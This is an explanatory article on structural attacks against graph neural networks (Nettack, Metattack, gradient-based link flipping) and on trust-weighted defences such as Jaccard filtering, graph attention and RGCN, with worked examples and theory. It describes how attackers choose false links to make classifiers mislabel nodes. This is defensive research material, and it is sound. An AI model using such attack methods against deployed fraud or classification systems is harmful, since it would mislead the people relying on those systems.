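# Trust-weighted attention as a defence of graph neural networks against structural attacks

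## How can a few false links mislead a graph neural network?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes with links between some pairs. The nodes may be scientific papers linked by citations, or bank customers linked by payments. Each node usually also has features, a list of numbers that describe it on its own. The model uses the links and the features, so the class it assigns to a node depends partly on the node's neighbours. This improves accuracy a good deal on many graphs, but it also means that someone who can add a few links around a node can change its predicted class. One family of defences gives each neighbour or link a trust score, so that doubtful neighbours count for less.

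Most research on these attacks concerns semi-supervised node classification, in which the model has every node's features and links during training but the correct classes of only a few nodes. The standard example is Cora, a graph of 5,429 citation links among 2,708 papers on seven topics. Each paper's features record which of 1,433 words occur in it. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained their graph convolutional network (GCN) with only 20 labelled papers per topic. It classified 81.5% of the test papers correctly, while a comparable network that ignored the citations classified 55.1% correctly.

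Graph neural networks benefit from homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class or have similar features. Papers on neural networks mostly cite other papers on neural networks, so the words in linked papers help classify a paper whose own words are ambiguous. Attackers exploit this tendency by adding false links. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a credit-scoring system in which fraudsters fake connections with several high-credit customers to evade the fraud detector.

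### Message passing and the GCN layer

*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes how a graph neural network updates its nodes through message passing. Every node holds a vector, which starts as the node's features. In each layer, the model updates that vector by combining it with a summary of the neighbours' vectors. Each neighbour's vector is called a message, and the combining step is called aggregation. After one layer a node's vector reflects its neighbours, and after two it also reflects the neighbours' neighbours. The order of the neighbours makes no difference, and the model applies the same trained update at every node.

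In a GCN the new vector of node $i$ is

$$h_i^{(l+1)}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j\in N(i)}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i\,d_j}}\;h_j^{(l)}W^{(l)}\Big)$$

where $h_j^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $j$ at layer $l$, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of numbers that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, typically one that replaces negative values with zero. The set $N(i)$ contains the neighbours of $i$ and also $i$ itself, and $d_i$ is the size of that set, so a node with three links has $d=4$. The product $h_j^{(l)}W^{(l)}$ is the message and the fraction in front is its weight.

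That fraction is the degree normalisation (a node's degree is its number of links). Dividing by $\sqrt{d_i}$ stops the sum for a paper with a hundred links from dwarfing the sum for a paper with three. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_j}$ reduces the weight of messages from heavily linked nodes, which makes sense because a link to a widely cited survey is weak evidence of a paper's topic. The weight depends only on degree, so two neighbours of equal degree count equally, regardless of their features or how the links were created.

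### One false link, worked by hand

In a single-layer example with two topics, each message can be reduced to one number, positive for "neural networks" and negative for "theory". The model assigns the topic by the sign of the weighted sum. The target is a neural-networks paper whose own words give a weak signal of 0.1. Its three genuine neighbours have messages of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Each of the four papers has three links, so every $d$ is 4 and every weight is $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 4}=0.25$.

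An attacker now links the target to a theory paper that previously had one link and whose message is −2.0. The target's $d$ rises to 5, and the theory paper's rises to 3.

| Sender | Message | Weight before | Contribution before | Weight after | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target itself | 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| Honest neighbour 1 | 0.6 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.224 | 0.134 |
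| Honest neighbour 2 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.224 | 0.112 |
| Honest neighbour 3 | 0.4 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.224 | 0.089 |
| False neighbour | −2.0 | – | – | 0.258 | −0.516 |
| Sum | | | **+0.400** | | **−0.161** |

The sum crosses zero and the paper changes topic. (GCN weights need not add up to one. Here they add up to 1.129 after the attack, and dividing by that total gives a weighted mean of −0.143, with the same sign.)

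One false link is enough here for two reasons. Its message lies far from the honest ones, and a single extreme value can shift a mean by any amount. The false neighbour also has few links, which gives it a larger weight than any honest neighbour. If the attacker had chosen an equally extreme theory paper with 49 links, its weight would have been 0.063 and the sum would have stayed at about +0.23. The number of false links needed also depends on the target's degree. If the target had thirty honest neighbours like these three, with an average message of 0.5, the attacker would need seven false links of the original kind.

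### What the attacker may do

A structural attack is a deliberate change to a graph's links, within a fixed budget, meant to make the model misclassify nodes. Following the general form that Jin and colleagues set out, the attacker looks for an altered set of links $\hat A$ that solves

$$\min_{\hat A}\ \sum_{u\in V_t}\ell_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat A,X)_u,\;y_u\big)\quad\text{with at most }\Delta\text{ changed links}$$

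Here $X$ holds the features, $y_u$ is the correct class of node $u$, $f_{\theta^*}$ is the model with trained parameters $\theta^*$, and $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is a loss that gets smaller as the model's answer gets worse. $V_t$ is the set of nodes that the attacker wants the model to misclassify.

The usual types of attack correspond to different choices in this formula. An evasion attack changes the links after $\theta^*$ has been trained on the clean graph, while a poisoning attack changes them before training. $V_t$ contains one chosen node in a targeted attack and the whole test set in a global attack. A targeted attack can be direct, changing the target's own links, or it can be an influence attack, which changes only links of other nodes and relies on the second layer to carry the effect to the target. Poisoning is the more natural threat in this setting, because semi-supervised training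 uses the whole graph, including the links of the nodes the model will later classify.

Attackers also differ in what they know. Many published attacks are transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes the changes against one model, usually an undefended GCN or a simplification of it, and then applies them to another. An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, is a harder test.

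### Three standard attacks

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, a targeted attack. It maximises the score of the target's best wrong class minus the score of its correct class. To reduce computation, it works on a stand-in model, a two-layer GCN without the non-linear step. It scores every permitted change, makes the one that raises the difference most, and repeats until the budget runs out. It permits only changes that leave the graph's overall degree distribution almost the same. Nettack can also alter features, but changes to links did more damage in the paper's experiments.

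Nettack's budget for each target was the target's degree plus two, so a target with three links allowed five changes. That is very few in a graph with thousands of links, but enough for false neighbours to outnumber the real ones. On Cora-ML, a version of the citation graph with 7,981 links, a GCN classified 90% of the chosen targets correctly before the attack and 1% after a direct attack and retraining. When Nettack could act only through five randomly picked neighbours of the target, 67% stayed correct. Linking targets to random nodes of other classes left 61% correct, so most of the harm from the direct attack came from choosing the changes carefully. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) includes Nettack, which is still a standard test.

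The second attack, usually called Metattack, comes from *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019). It is a global poisoning attack, which alters the graph before training to maximise the trained model's overall error. The method trains a stand-in model from start to finish and computes the meta-gradient, which measures how the final loss would respond to each possible link change. It then makes the most harmful change and trains again. The attacker doesn't know the correct classes of the test nodes, so the strongest version uses the stand-in model's predictions instead. Changing 5% of the links raised a GCN's error on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 24.5%. On Citeseer, another citation graph, the same share of changes made the GCN perform worse than a simple classifier that used only the node features.

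Metattack works by corrupting the network's training. When Zügner and Günnemann took parameters trained on the clean graph and applied them to a graph with a quarter of its links changed, accuracy fell only from 85% to 83%. Parameters trained on the poisoned graph classified only about half the nodes correctly, even when applied to the clean graph. A defence that starts weighting messages only after training would therefore come too late against this attack.

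Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, used projected gradient descent, a method from continuous optimisation. A link either exists or does not, so it can't be changed in small steps. The attack therefore gives every pair of nodes (nearly four million pairs in Cora-ML) a number between 0 and 1 for how far it flips that pair. Each step moves all the numbers in the direction that lowers the attack loss summed over the nodes. The projection then subtracts a common amount from all of them and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1, so that their total stays within the budget. Finally, the method treats the numbers as probabilities, draws several sets of pairs to flip, and keeps the most damaging set that the budget allows. With the model's parameters fixed, this is an evasion attack. A min-max version alternates these steps with retraining.

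### The links that attacks add

But the early attacks, Nettack among them, followed a pattern that helped defenders. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that these attacks added links more often than they removed them, and tended to connect the target to nodes with different features and a different class. Node 200 of Cora-ML, for example, had three links. Nettack removed its link to a paper with similar words and added links to two papers that shared no words with node 200.

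Wu and colleagues measured likeness with the Jaccard similarity. For two nodes $u$ and $v$ whose features are all 0 or 1, it is

$$J_{u,v}=\frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}}$$

where $M_{11}$ counts the features that both nodes have, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count those that only one of them has. If one paper contains 10 of the listed words, another contains 12, and they share 4, the similarity is 4/18, or 0.22. Values on real links can be much lower. The "similar" neighbour that node 200 lost scored 0.113.

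The weighting idea came from a small experiment. Wu and colleagues picked a single node that the GCN classified with high confidence and attacked it with Nettack, and the model then misclassified it with a confidence of 0.998. They retrained the model on the attacked graph, this time letting training adjust the weight of each link along with the model's other parameters. The retrained model classified the node correctly, with a confidence of 0.912. Most of the links between nodes with nothing in common received low weights, although the training objective had no term for similarity or attacks. A result from one node is weak evidence, but it suggested that a model might discount false links without anybody deleting them.

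The paper's actual defence is cruder and needs less computation. Before training, it computes the Jaccard similarity of the two nodes joined by each link and deletes any link that scores zero. Accuracy on clean graphs barely changed, going from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. Under Nettack, the GCN classified 77.5% of 40 chosen Citeseer targets correctly with the defence, up from 2.5% without it.

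Those are large gains for one pass over the links, but the attacks in this test took no account of the filter. An attacker who knows the rule can look for a harmful neighbour that shares a single word with the target. The filter also cannot work on graphs whose nodes have no features. Moreover, dissimilarity between nodes does not fully explain why a link is harmful. In the Metattack experiments on Cora-ML, 71.4% of the changes were new links between nodes of different classes. Yet a baseline that removed random links within classes and added random links between them raised the GCN's error only to 18.0%, against Metattack's 24.5%, even though it used the correct class of every node. Zügner and Günnemann also compared the added links with ordinary ones by path length, by centrality and by the degrees of the nodes they joined. They found no clear difference, only a slight tendency for the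 added links to join distant nodes and nodes of low degree. The tendency towards low-degree nodes is expected from the way the GCN weights links.

### From deleting links to weighting them

Deletion is all or nothing. With a threshold at zero, a false link with a similarity of 0.01 keeps its full weight; with a threshold at 0.12, node 200 loses an honest neighbour. The alternative is to keep the link and scale its message. In its simplest form this puts one more factor into the GCN layer:

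$$h_i^{(l+1)}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j\in N(i)}t_{ij}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i\,d_j}}\;h_j^{(l)}W^{(l)}\Big)$$

The link from $j$ to $i$ has a trust score $t_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. Before aggregation, the model multiplies each message by an attention weight, which here is the product of the trust score and the degree term. Graph attention networks (GATs) already learn attention weights from the features of the two linked nodes, but they are trained to classify well, without accounting for attacks.

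In the worked example, a trust score of 0.1 on the false link shrinks its contribution from −0.516 to −0.052. The sum returns to +0.30, and the network again assigns the paper to its correct topic. Any score below about 0.69 would have corrected the result, provided that the honest links kept a score of 1. If the defence had also halved its scores for the three honest neighbours, the false link would have needed a score below 0.36. A defence that lowers every score alike therefore gains very little. It has to score false links lower than honest ones.

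Defences get these scores in four ways. Some estimate how uncertain a node's vector is and turn high uncertainty into low weight. Others, such as the Jaccard filter, compare the two nodes that a link connects and give the link low weight if they are dissimilar. A third group plants false links in graphs and trains the model to give them little attention. A fourth uses recorded ratings from networks where users have stated whom they do and do not trust. "Trust score" here covers all of these, including the many that the original papers describe only as variance, similarity or attention.

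## Why does ordinary learned attention not already protect the network?

In published tests, graph attention networks (GATs) do about as badly as GCNs under a targeted attack. One might expect ordinary training to teach a GAT to give a false neighbour little weight, because attention weights depend on the nodes' features and a false neighbour tends to have unfamiliar ones.

### How a GAT computes its weights

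A GAT layer, as Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, define it, begins by multiplying every node's vector by the same trained matrix $W$. It then computes a score for each pair of linked nodes:

$$e_{ij}=\text{LeakyReLU}\big([\,h_iW\,\|\,h_jW\,]\;\mathbf a\big)$$

The symbol $\|$ joins the two vectors end to end, and $\mathbf a$ is a trained list of numbers, one for each entry of the joined vector. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. Finally, a function called the softmax turns the scores around node $i$ into attention weights, and these take the place of the degree fraction in the GCN:

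$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k\in N(i)}\exp(e_{ik})},\qquad h_i'=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j\in N(i)}\alpha_{ij}\,h_jW\Big)$$

The weights are positive and add up to one. As before, $N(i)$ includes node $i$ itself. In practice a layer runs several copies of this calculation, called heads, each with its own $W$ and $\mathbf a$. It joins their outputs end to end, or averages them in the last layer.

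The earlier example of a neural-networks paper with one false link shows how this could help. Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix and both entries of $\mathbf a$ are 1. The pair score is then LeakyReLU applied to the sum of the two messages. The right-hand half of the table repeats the calculation for a theory paper with every sign reversed.

| Sender | Message | Weight | Message, signs reversed | Weight |
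|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target itself | 0.1 | 0.165 | −0.1 | 0.093 |
| Honest neighbour 1 | 0.6 | 0.273 | −0.6 | 0.084 |
| Honest neighbour 2 | 0.5 | 0.247 | −0.5 | 0.086 |
| Honest neighbour 3 | 0.4 | 0.223 | −0.4 | 0.088 |
| False neighbour | −2.0 | 0.093 | 2.0 | 0.649 |
| Weighted sum | | **+0.21** | | **+1.16** |

Attention classifies the neural-networks paper correctly, whereas a plain mean of the five messages (−0.08) would misclassify it. For the theory paper, attention does far worse than the mean because it gives the false neighbour 65% of the weight. The pair score here rises with the neighbour's message regardless of the target's own, so the same neighbours rank highest for every target. A second head with the signs of $\mathbf a$ reversed would protect the theory paper but give 65% of the weight to the neural-networks paper's false neighbour.

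Real features have hundreds of dimensions and training sets $\mathbf a$, so a trained GAT need not behave like this. But no single head can rank neighbours by how well they match the target, because the formula adds a term for the target to a term for the neighbour, and LeakyReLU preserves order.

### GATs under attack

Learned attention weights help a little on clean graphs. *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, reports 83.0% accuracy for a GAT on Cora against 81.5% for a GCN, and 72.5% against 70.9% on Citeseer. On Pubmed, a larger citation graph, both reached 79.0%. On Cora and Citeseer, the GAT also beat the paper's own model, RGCN, which lowers the weight of high-variance messages.

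Zhu and colleagues then added random links before training, from 10% to 100% of the number of genuine links. Although these links weren't chosen to do harm, the GAT's accuracy dropped rapidly and its lead disappeared, while RGCN stayed ahead of both other models on all three graphs. The researchers ran the GAT with its default settings and were comparing it with their own model, so a GAT tuned for noisy graphs might have done better.

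Links chosen by an attacker do much more damage. In *GNNGUARD*, a paper about a defence that weights links by similarity, Zhang and Zitnik (2020) attacked several undefended models with Nettack. For each of 40 target nodes, they allowed as many link changes as the node had links and retrained the model on the poisoned graph. They used Cora, Citeseer, ogbn-arxiv (a larger graph of computer-science papers) and a graph of interacting proteins in which the task is to predict diseases.

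| Graph | GCN, no attack | GCN, attacked | GAT, no attack | GAT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.826 | 0.250 | 0.827 | 0.245 |
| Citeseer | 0.721 | 0.175 | 0.718 | 0.265 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.667 | 0.235 | 0.669 | 0.210 |
| Proteins | 0.682 | 0.215 | 0.714 | 0.205 |

Under attack, the GAT kept nine points more accuracy than the GCN on Citeseer and slightly less on the other three graphs. With 40 targets, the half-point gap on Cora amounts to less than one node. Zhang and Zitnik chose only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack, so accuracy on those targets would have started at 100%. The "no attack" figures therefore seem to describe a wider test set, and the true damage is probably larger than the table shows.

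This was a transfer attack from a simplified GCN, which has no learned attention weights, and the GAT fell to it anyway.

### Why training does not teach distrust

The training loss has no term for false links and measures only whether the network assigns the right classes to the few labelled nodes. On a clean homophilous graph, most of a node's neighbours share its class, so many different sets of attention weights give the right answer. A network that would give a false link too much weight therefore has almost the same loss as one that would not.

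Poisoning makes this worse because the network fits $W$ and $\mathbf a$ to a graph that contains the false links. In a direct attack, those links surround a test node whose class doesn't enter the loss, so the loss doesn't penalise giving them high attention weights. A global attack can also put false links around labelled nodes. Training then fits the parameters to classify those nodes correctly with the false messages included, so the attacker partly influences which neighbours the network learns to treat as useful.

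In the one-node experiment by Wu and colleagues, retraining on the attacked graph did lower most of the suspicious weights, but every link there had its own adjustable weight. A GAT applies one formula to the whole graph, so it can't lower the weight of one link without also affecting other links between similar pairs of nodes.

The softmax adds another difficulty because it makes the weights around a node sum to one. Each neighbour's share therefore depends on how its score compares with the others, and lowering every score by the same amount changes nothing. Suppose that attention works fairly well and gives a false neighbour a quarter of the weight of an honest one. If a target with three honest neighbours (and itself) gains two false ones, they receive 0.5/4.5 of its weight, or 11%. If the attacker also removes the three honest links, making five changes in all, the false neighbours'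 share rises to 0.5/1.5, or 33%, although their scores are the same. The simple trust-weighted GCN layer described earlier does not have this constraint, so it can shrink one message towards zero and leave the others unchanged.

### When attention can recognise a false link

For random graphs drawn from the contextual stochastic block model, theory gives fairly exact conditions under which attention can recognise links between classes. Each graph has $n$ nodes, and each node belongs to one of two classes with equal probability. Two nodes are linked with probability $p$ if they are in the same class and $q$ if they are in different classes. A node's features are normally distributed around $+\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The ratio $\kappa=\|\mu\|/\sigma$ measures how clearly the features separate the classes.

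Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Attention Retrospective*, ask when a score computed from two nodes' features can tell a link within a class from a link between classes. Let $x_i$ be node $i$'s position along the line between the two class centres. The pair $(x_i,x_j)$ has matching signs if the nodes look alike and opposite signs if they don't. No single straight line through the plane of possible pairs separates these two cases (logicians call this the XOR problem), so the one-layer score in the original GAT can't do it. A score with two layers can, and the one in their proof simplifies to

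$$\Psi_{ij}=s\,\big(|x_i+x_j|-|x_i-x_j|\big)$$

with a constant $s>0$. It is positive if the signs match and negative if they differ. In the worked example with $s=5$, each honest neighbour scores 1 and the false one −1. The softmax then gives the false neighbour only 3% of the weight, and the weighted sum is +0.32. The reversed example comes out correctly too.

Fountoulakis and colleagues prove that if $\kappa$ grows faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$, this score classifies every link correctly with probability approaching one as $n$ grows. If $p$ and $q$ are also at least of order $\log^2 n/n$, so that the average number of links per node is at least of order $\log^2 n$, attention classifies every node correctly, even if $p=q$ and the graph carries no information. But features this clear make the graph unnecessary, because a linear classifier that looks at each node alone also classifies every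 node correctly.

In the hard regime, where $\kappa$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, any score that uses only the two nodes' features misclassifies at least a fraction $2\,\Phi_c(\kappa)^2$ of the links between classes, where $\Phi_c(\kappa)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $\kappa$. This lower bound is 5% for $\kappa=1$ and 19% for $\kappa=0.5$. In the original GAT, if $\kappa$ stays below a constant and $\sigma$ and the trained parameters are bounded, then for almost every node at least nine-tenths of the weights in each class are within a constant factor of $1/|N(i)|$, the weight in a plain average.

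Even perfect scores have limits. Fountoulakis and colleagues also consider attention that somehow knows which links cross between classes and gives those links almost no weight. It still misclassifies some nodes if

$$\|\mu\|\le M\,\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n(p+q)}\,\big(1-\max(p,q)\big)}$$

for a suitable constant $M$. Averaging over honest neighbours reduces the noise in their features but doesn't remove it, and below this threshold the remaining noise exceeds the signal at some nodes. With plain averaging the threshold is higher by a factor of $(p+q)/|p-q|$, which becomes very large as $p$ and $q$ approach each other. Good trust scores can remove that factor and no more.

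### When plain averaging does better

Attention can also do harm. *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same random graphs with $p>q$ and one feature per node. Its pair score is $+t$ if the two features have the same sign and $-t$ if they don't, so $t=0$ gives plain averaging. The paper defines structure noise as $(p+q)/(p-q)$ and feature noise as $\sigma/\mu$.

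If feature noise is low, specifically $o(1/\sqrt{\log n})$, a layer changes the distance of each class centre from zero from $\mu$ to

$$\mu'=\frac{p\,e^{t}-q\,e^{-t}}{p\,e^{t}+q\,e^{-t}}\;\mu$$

For a node with three neighbours in its own class for every two in the other, plain averaging keeps only 20% of the signal, while attention with $t=1$ keeps 83%. Attention helps most when structure noise is high, and a larger $t$ is better.

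If feature noise grows without bound while structure noise stays bounded, the result reverses. The signs of the features become nearly random, and so do the attention weights. The variance after the attention layer then has a part proportional to $(e^t-e^{-t})^2\sigma^2$ that extra neighbours do not average away. Plain averaging improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of order $\sqrt{n(p+q)}$, while attention may not improve it at all. Ma and colleagues summarise this as a comparison of the two kinds of noise, but their proofs cover only these extremes, and they offer conjectures for much of the range between them.

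Their experiments on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed fit the theory. A two-layer GAT beat a GCN when little random noise was added to the features, but fell behind as the noise increased. A mixed network, with plain averaging in the first layer and attention in the second, stayed accurate throughout. That order suits noisy features but looks riskier against a structural attack, since the first layer would mix in the false messages before attention could reduce their weight.

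### From random noise to a chosen attack

These theorems don't show that training on a poisoned graph will produce attention that resists false links. They might suggest that attention can be a good defence when the features are clear, because false links are structure noise. Fountoulakis and colleagues prove that attention with their two-layer score can do at least as well as the better of plain averaging and a linear classifier on the features, provided that $s$ suits the graph. With $s=0$ it is plain averaging, and with a very large $s$ it gives each node the same class as the best linear classifier. But they set the parameters by hand from the known class centres, in the experiments as well as the proofs, rather than learning them.

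Attention with a large $s$ also depends heavily on the target's own features. If the target's message in the worked example changes from 0.1 to −0.1, as if its few words happened to suggest theory, and $s$ stays at 5, the false neighbour looks like a match and gets 42% of the weight, while each honest neighbour gets under 6%. Targets with misleading features are common, since Kipf and Welling's network without citations misclassified nearly half of Cora's test papers.

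The model's graphs are also much denser than the usual test graphs. For a graph of Cora's size, $\log^2 n$ is about 62, while the average paper in Cora has four links. The density condition ignores constant factors, and Fountoulakis and colleagues expect similar results for sparser graphs, but they haven't proved them. Density matters because it gives every node nearly the same mix of neighbours, with a share of about $p/(p+q)$ from its own class. An attacker can greatly change one node's mix while leaving the mix across the whole graph almost unchanged.

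Random noise is a weaker test than a chosen attack. Nettack, a chosen attack, harmed a GCN far more than random links to other classes did. A GAT that loses accuracy quickly under random links is therefore vulnerable even without a chosen attack.

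## How can a node's uncertainty be turned into a lower weight?

The Robust Graph Convolutional Network (RGCN) stores a variance with every number in a node's vector, as a measure of uncertainty, and shrinks messages from nodes whose variance is high. The design is based on Zhu and colleagues' observation that attackers tend to link nodes from different communities, so an attacked node receives conflicting messages. These messages can only move a plain vector to a new position, whereas a probability distribution could "absorb" the attack by increasing its variance.

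The weighting was also meant to stop the damage from spreading. In a GCN, an attacked node passes its distorted vector to its neighbours in the next layer. If attacked nodes had large variances, and large variances meant small weights, the neighbours would receive less of the distortion.

### Nodes as Gaussian distributions

Each entry of a node's vector in a GCN is one exact number. In RGCN it is a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which takes two numbers: a mean for the centre of the curve and a variance for its spread. Node $j$ at layer $l$ therefore has a list of means $\mu_j^{(l)}$ and an equally long list of variances $v_j^{(l)}$:

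$$h_j^{(l)}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu_j^{(l)},\ \text{diag}(v_j^{(l)})\big)$$

"diag" puts the variances on the diagonal of a matrix that is zero elsewhere, so the entries of a node's vector vary independently. This keeps the model small. In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues gave RGCN 16 means and 16 variances per node to match the GCN's 32 hidden values per node.

Aggregation now has to add up distributions, and for independent Gaussians there is an exact rule. If $x_1,\dots,x_n$ have means $\mu_j$ and variances $v_j$, then for any fixed weights $w_j$

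$$\sum_j w_jx_j\ \sim\ \mathcal N\Big(\sum_j w_j\mu_j,\ \sum_j w_j^2v_j\Big)$$

The weights are squared in the variance because doubling a quantity doubles its typical deviation and so quadruples its variance. If two messages each have a variance of 0.1, their average has a variance of 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.05. Averaging reduces uncertainty here, as it does for repeated measurements of a single length.

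### From variance to weight

RGCN computes each sender's attention weights from its variances:

$$\alpha_j^{(l)}=\exp\big(-\gamma\,v_j^{(l)}\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how steeply the weight falls as the variance rises. Zhu and colleagues used $\gamma=1$ throughout their main tests, which gives a weight of 1 for a variance of 0, 0.61 for a variance of 0.5, and 0.14 for a variance of 2. With $\gamma=0$, every weight is 1. The formula applies to each dimension separately, so a message can shrink only slightly in one dimension and a lot in another.

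With these weights and the sum rule, a layer computes

$$\mu_i^{(l+1)}=\text{ELU}\Big(\sum_{j\in N(i)}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_id_j}}\big(\mu_j^{(l)}\odot\alpha_j^{(l)}\big)W_\mu^{(l)}\Big)$$

$$v_i^{(l+1)}=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in N(i)}\frac{1}{d_id_j}\big(v_j^{(l)}\odot\alpha_j^{(l)}\odot\alpha_j^{(l)}\big)W_v^{(l)}\Big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first line is the GCN layer with one extra factor, the trust score $\alpha_j$. In the second line, the degree fraction and the trust score are both squared, as the rule for sums requires. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which keeps the variances from becoming negative. ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged and maps negative ones smoothly to values between −1 and 0, so means can still be negative.

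The node features $x_j$ are exact numbers with no variance, so the first layer has to create one. It does this with two trained matrices and no sum over neighbours (this is equation 10 of the paper):

$$\mu_j^{(1)}=\text{ELU}\big(x_jW_\mu^{(0)}\big),\qquad v_j^{(1)}=\text{ReLU}\big(x_jW_v^{(0)}\big)$$

RGCN's layers only approximate how Gaussian distributions pass through a network. When a matrix $W$ multiplies a Gaussian vector, the squares of the entries of $W$ determine the new variances, but RGCN trains a separate matrix $W_v$ for them. It also applies the non-linear functions directly to the means and the variances, because the exact calculation is intractable. So $v$ is a second trained vector that is used as a variance. The extra computation is modest, and the running time still grows linearly with the number of nodes and links.

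### One honest and one false message

Suppose a node receives an honest message with mean +1 and variance 0.1, and a false one with mean −5. The example is one-dimensional, sets $\gamma=1$, and leaves out the matrices, the non-linear functions and the degree fractions. The table lists the false message twice, once with a high variance and once with a low one.

| Message | Mean | Variance | Weight | Contribution to mean | Contribution to variance |
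|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | +1 | 0.1 | 0.905 | +0.905 | 0.082 |
| False, high variance | −5 | 2 | 0.135 | −0.677 | 0.037 |
| False, low variance | −5 | 0.1 | 0.905 | −4.524 | 0.082 |

Without weights the two means add up to −4 and the node gets the wrong class. If the false message has a variance of 2, the weighted sum is +0.23 and the class is right. With a variance of 0.1 the sum is −3.62, and the defence has achieved almost nothing, because it shrank both messages equally. The false message's variance has to exceed the honest one's by more than $\ln 5$, or about 1.61, before the sum turns positive. (In the full model ELU keeps a mean above −1, but positive means have no ceiling and the next matrix can reverse the signs.)

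RGCN does not rescale the weights to add up to one. A GAT's softmax would give two equally doubtful messages a weight of one half each, while RGCN leaves both at 0.135. Lowering the weight of one message in RGCN therefore doesn't raise the weights of the others, and a node with only doubtful neighbours gets a short vector that has little effect in the next layer. Rescaling would not change the sign of a single sum, since it multiplies every term by the same positive number. Small individual weights also don't limit the combined effect of several false neighbours. In the example, a second false message with a variance of 2 would bring the sum to −0.45.

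### How training sets the variances

Nobody tells the network which nodes are uncertain. Training has to find useful variances through the loss, and the classification part of the loss reaches them in two ways: through the weights $\alpha$, and through random sampling at the output. After the last layer $L$, RGCN draws one vector of class scores for each node,

$$z_i=\mu_i^{(L)}+\varepsilon\odot\sqrt{v_i^{(L)}},\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

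and a softmax turns $z_i$ into class probabilities. Drawing $\varepsilon$ first and then scaling it is known as the reparameterisation trick. Once $\varepsilon$ has a value, $z_i$ is an ordinary smooth function of the means and variances, so gradient descent can adjust both.

Sampling penalises a large output variance at labelled nodes. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one has a mean score 1 higher than the other. The wrong class scores higher in about 1% of draws if both scores have a variance of 0.1, but in 31% if both have a variance of 2.

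The full loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}+\beta_1\sum_i \text{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_i^{(1)},\text{diag}(v_i^{(1)}))\,\big\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)+\beta_2\Big(\|W_\mu^{(0)}\|_2^2+\|W_v^{(0)}\|_2^2\Big)$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}$ is the standard cross-entropy, which penalises low probabilities for the correct classes of labelled nodes. The middle term applies the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, to every node, labelled or not. Zhu and colleagues included it to keep the first-layer vectors close to Gaussians. The last term, called L2 regularisation, penalises large entries in the first layer's matrices. They set both $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ to 0.0005. Their sample implementation, adapted from Kipf's GCN code, lets users set $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\gamma$.

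For a single dimension the divergence is

$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2+v-1-\ln v\big)$$

which is zero at $\mu=0$ and $v=1$. The mean and the variance appear in separate terms, so the loss does not push a node with an extreme mean towards a high variance. It does pull extreme means towards zero, which limits how far one message can drag a sum. If every variance reached its preferred value of 1, every message would have a weight of 0.37, and weights that are equal for all senders offer no protection. Any useful differences between senders therefore have to come from the classification loss.

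### What the variance can detect

The equations can be used to test the claim that the variance absorbs an attack, although Zhu and colleagues do not do this. The first-layer variance depends only on a node's features and on trained parameters. An evasion attack that changes only links alters neither, so the first-layer variances and the weights computed from them stay the same. In a two-layer RGCN built as the paper's pseudo-code describes, these are the only attention weights, because the second layer's variances are used only for sampling.

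In a poisoning attack, by contrast, the network trains $W_v^{(0)}$ on the altered graph. If papers with certain words send misleading messages to labelled nodes, training can raise the variance associated with those words. This could help against a global attack that plants many false links around labelled nodes. A targeted attack provides very little training signal, as with the GAT, because the target's class is not in the loss.

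The false neighbour in a structural attack is also usually a genuine node. A theory paper that an attacker links to a neural-networks paper has normal features for a theory paper, which don't warrant a high variance. Because $\alpha_j$ depends on the sender, not the link, RGCN can't lower the theory paper's weight at the target and keep it high at other theory papers. Even a higher variance at the target would not weaken the false messages coming in. It would shrink the messages that the target sends, including its own genuine signal to itself, because $N(i)$ includes node $i$.

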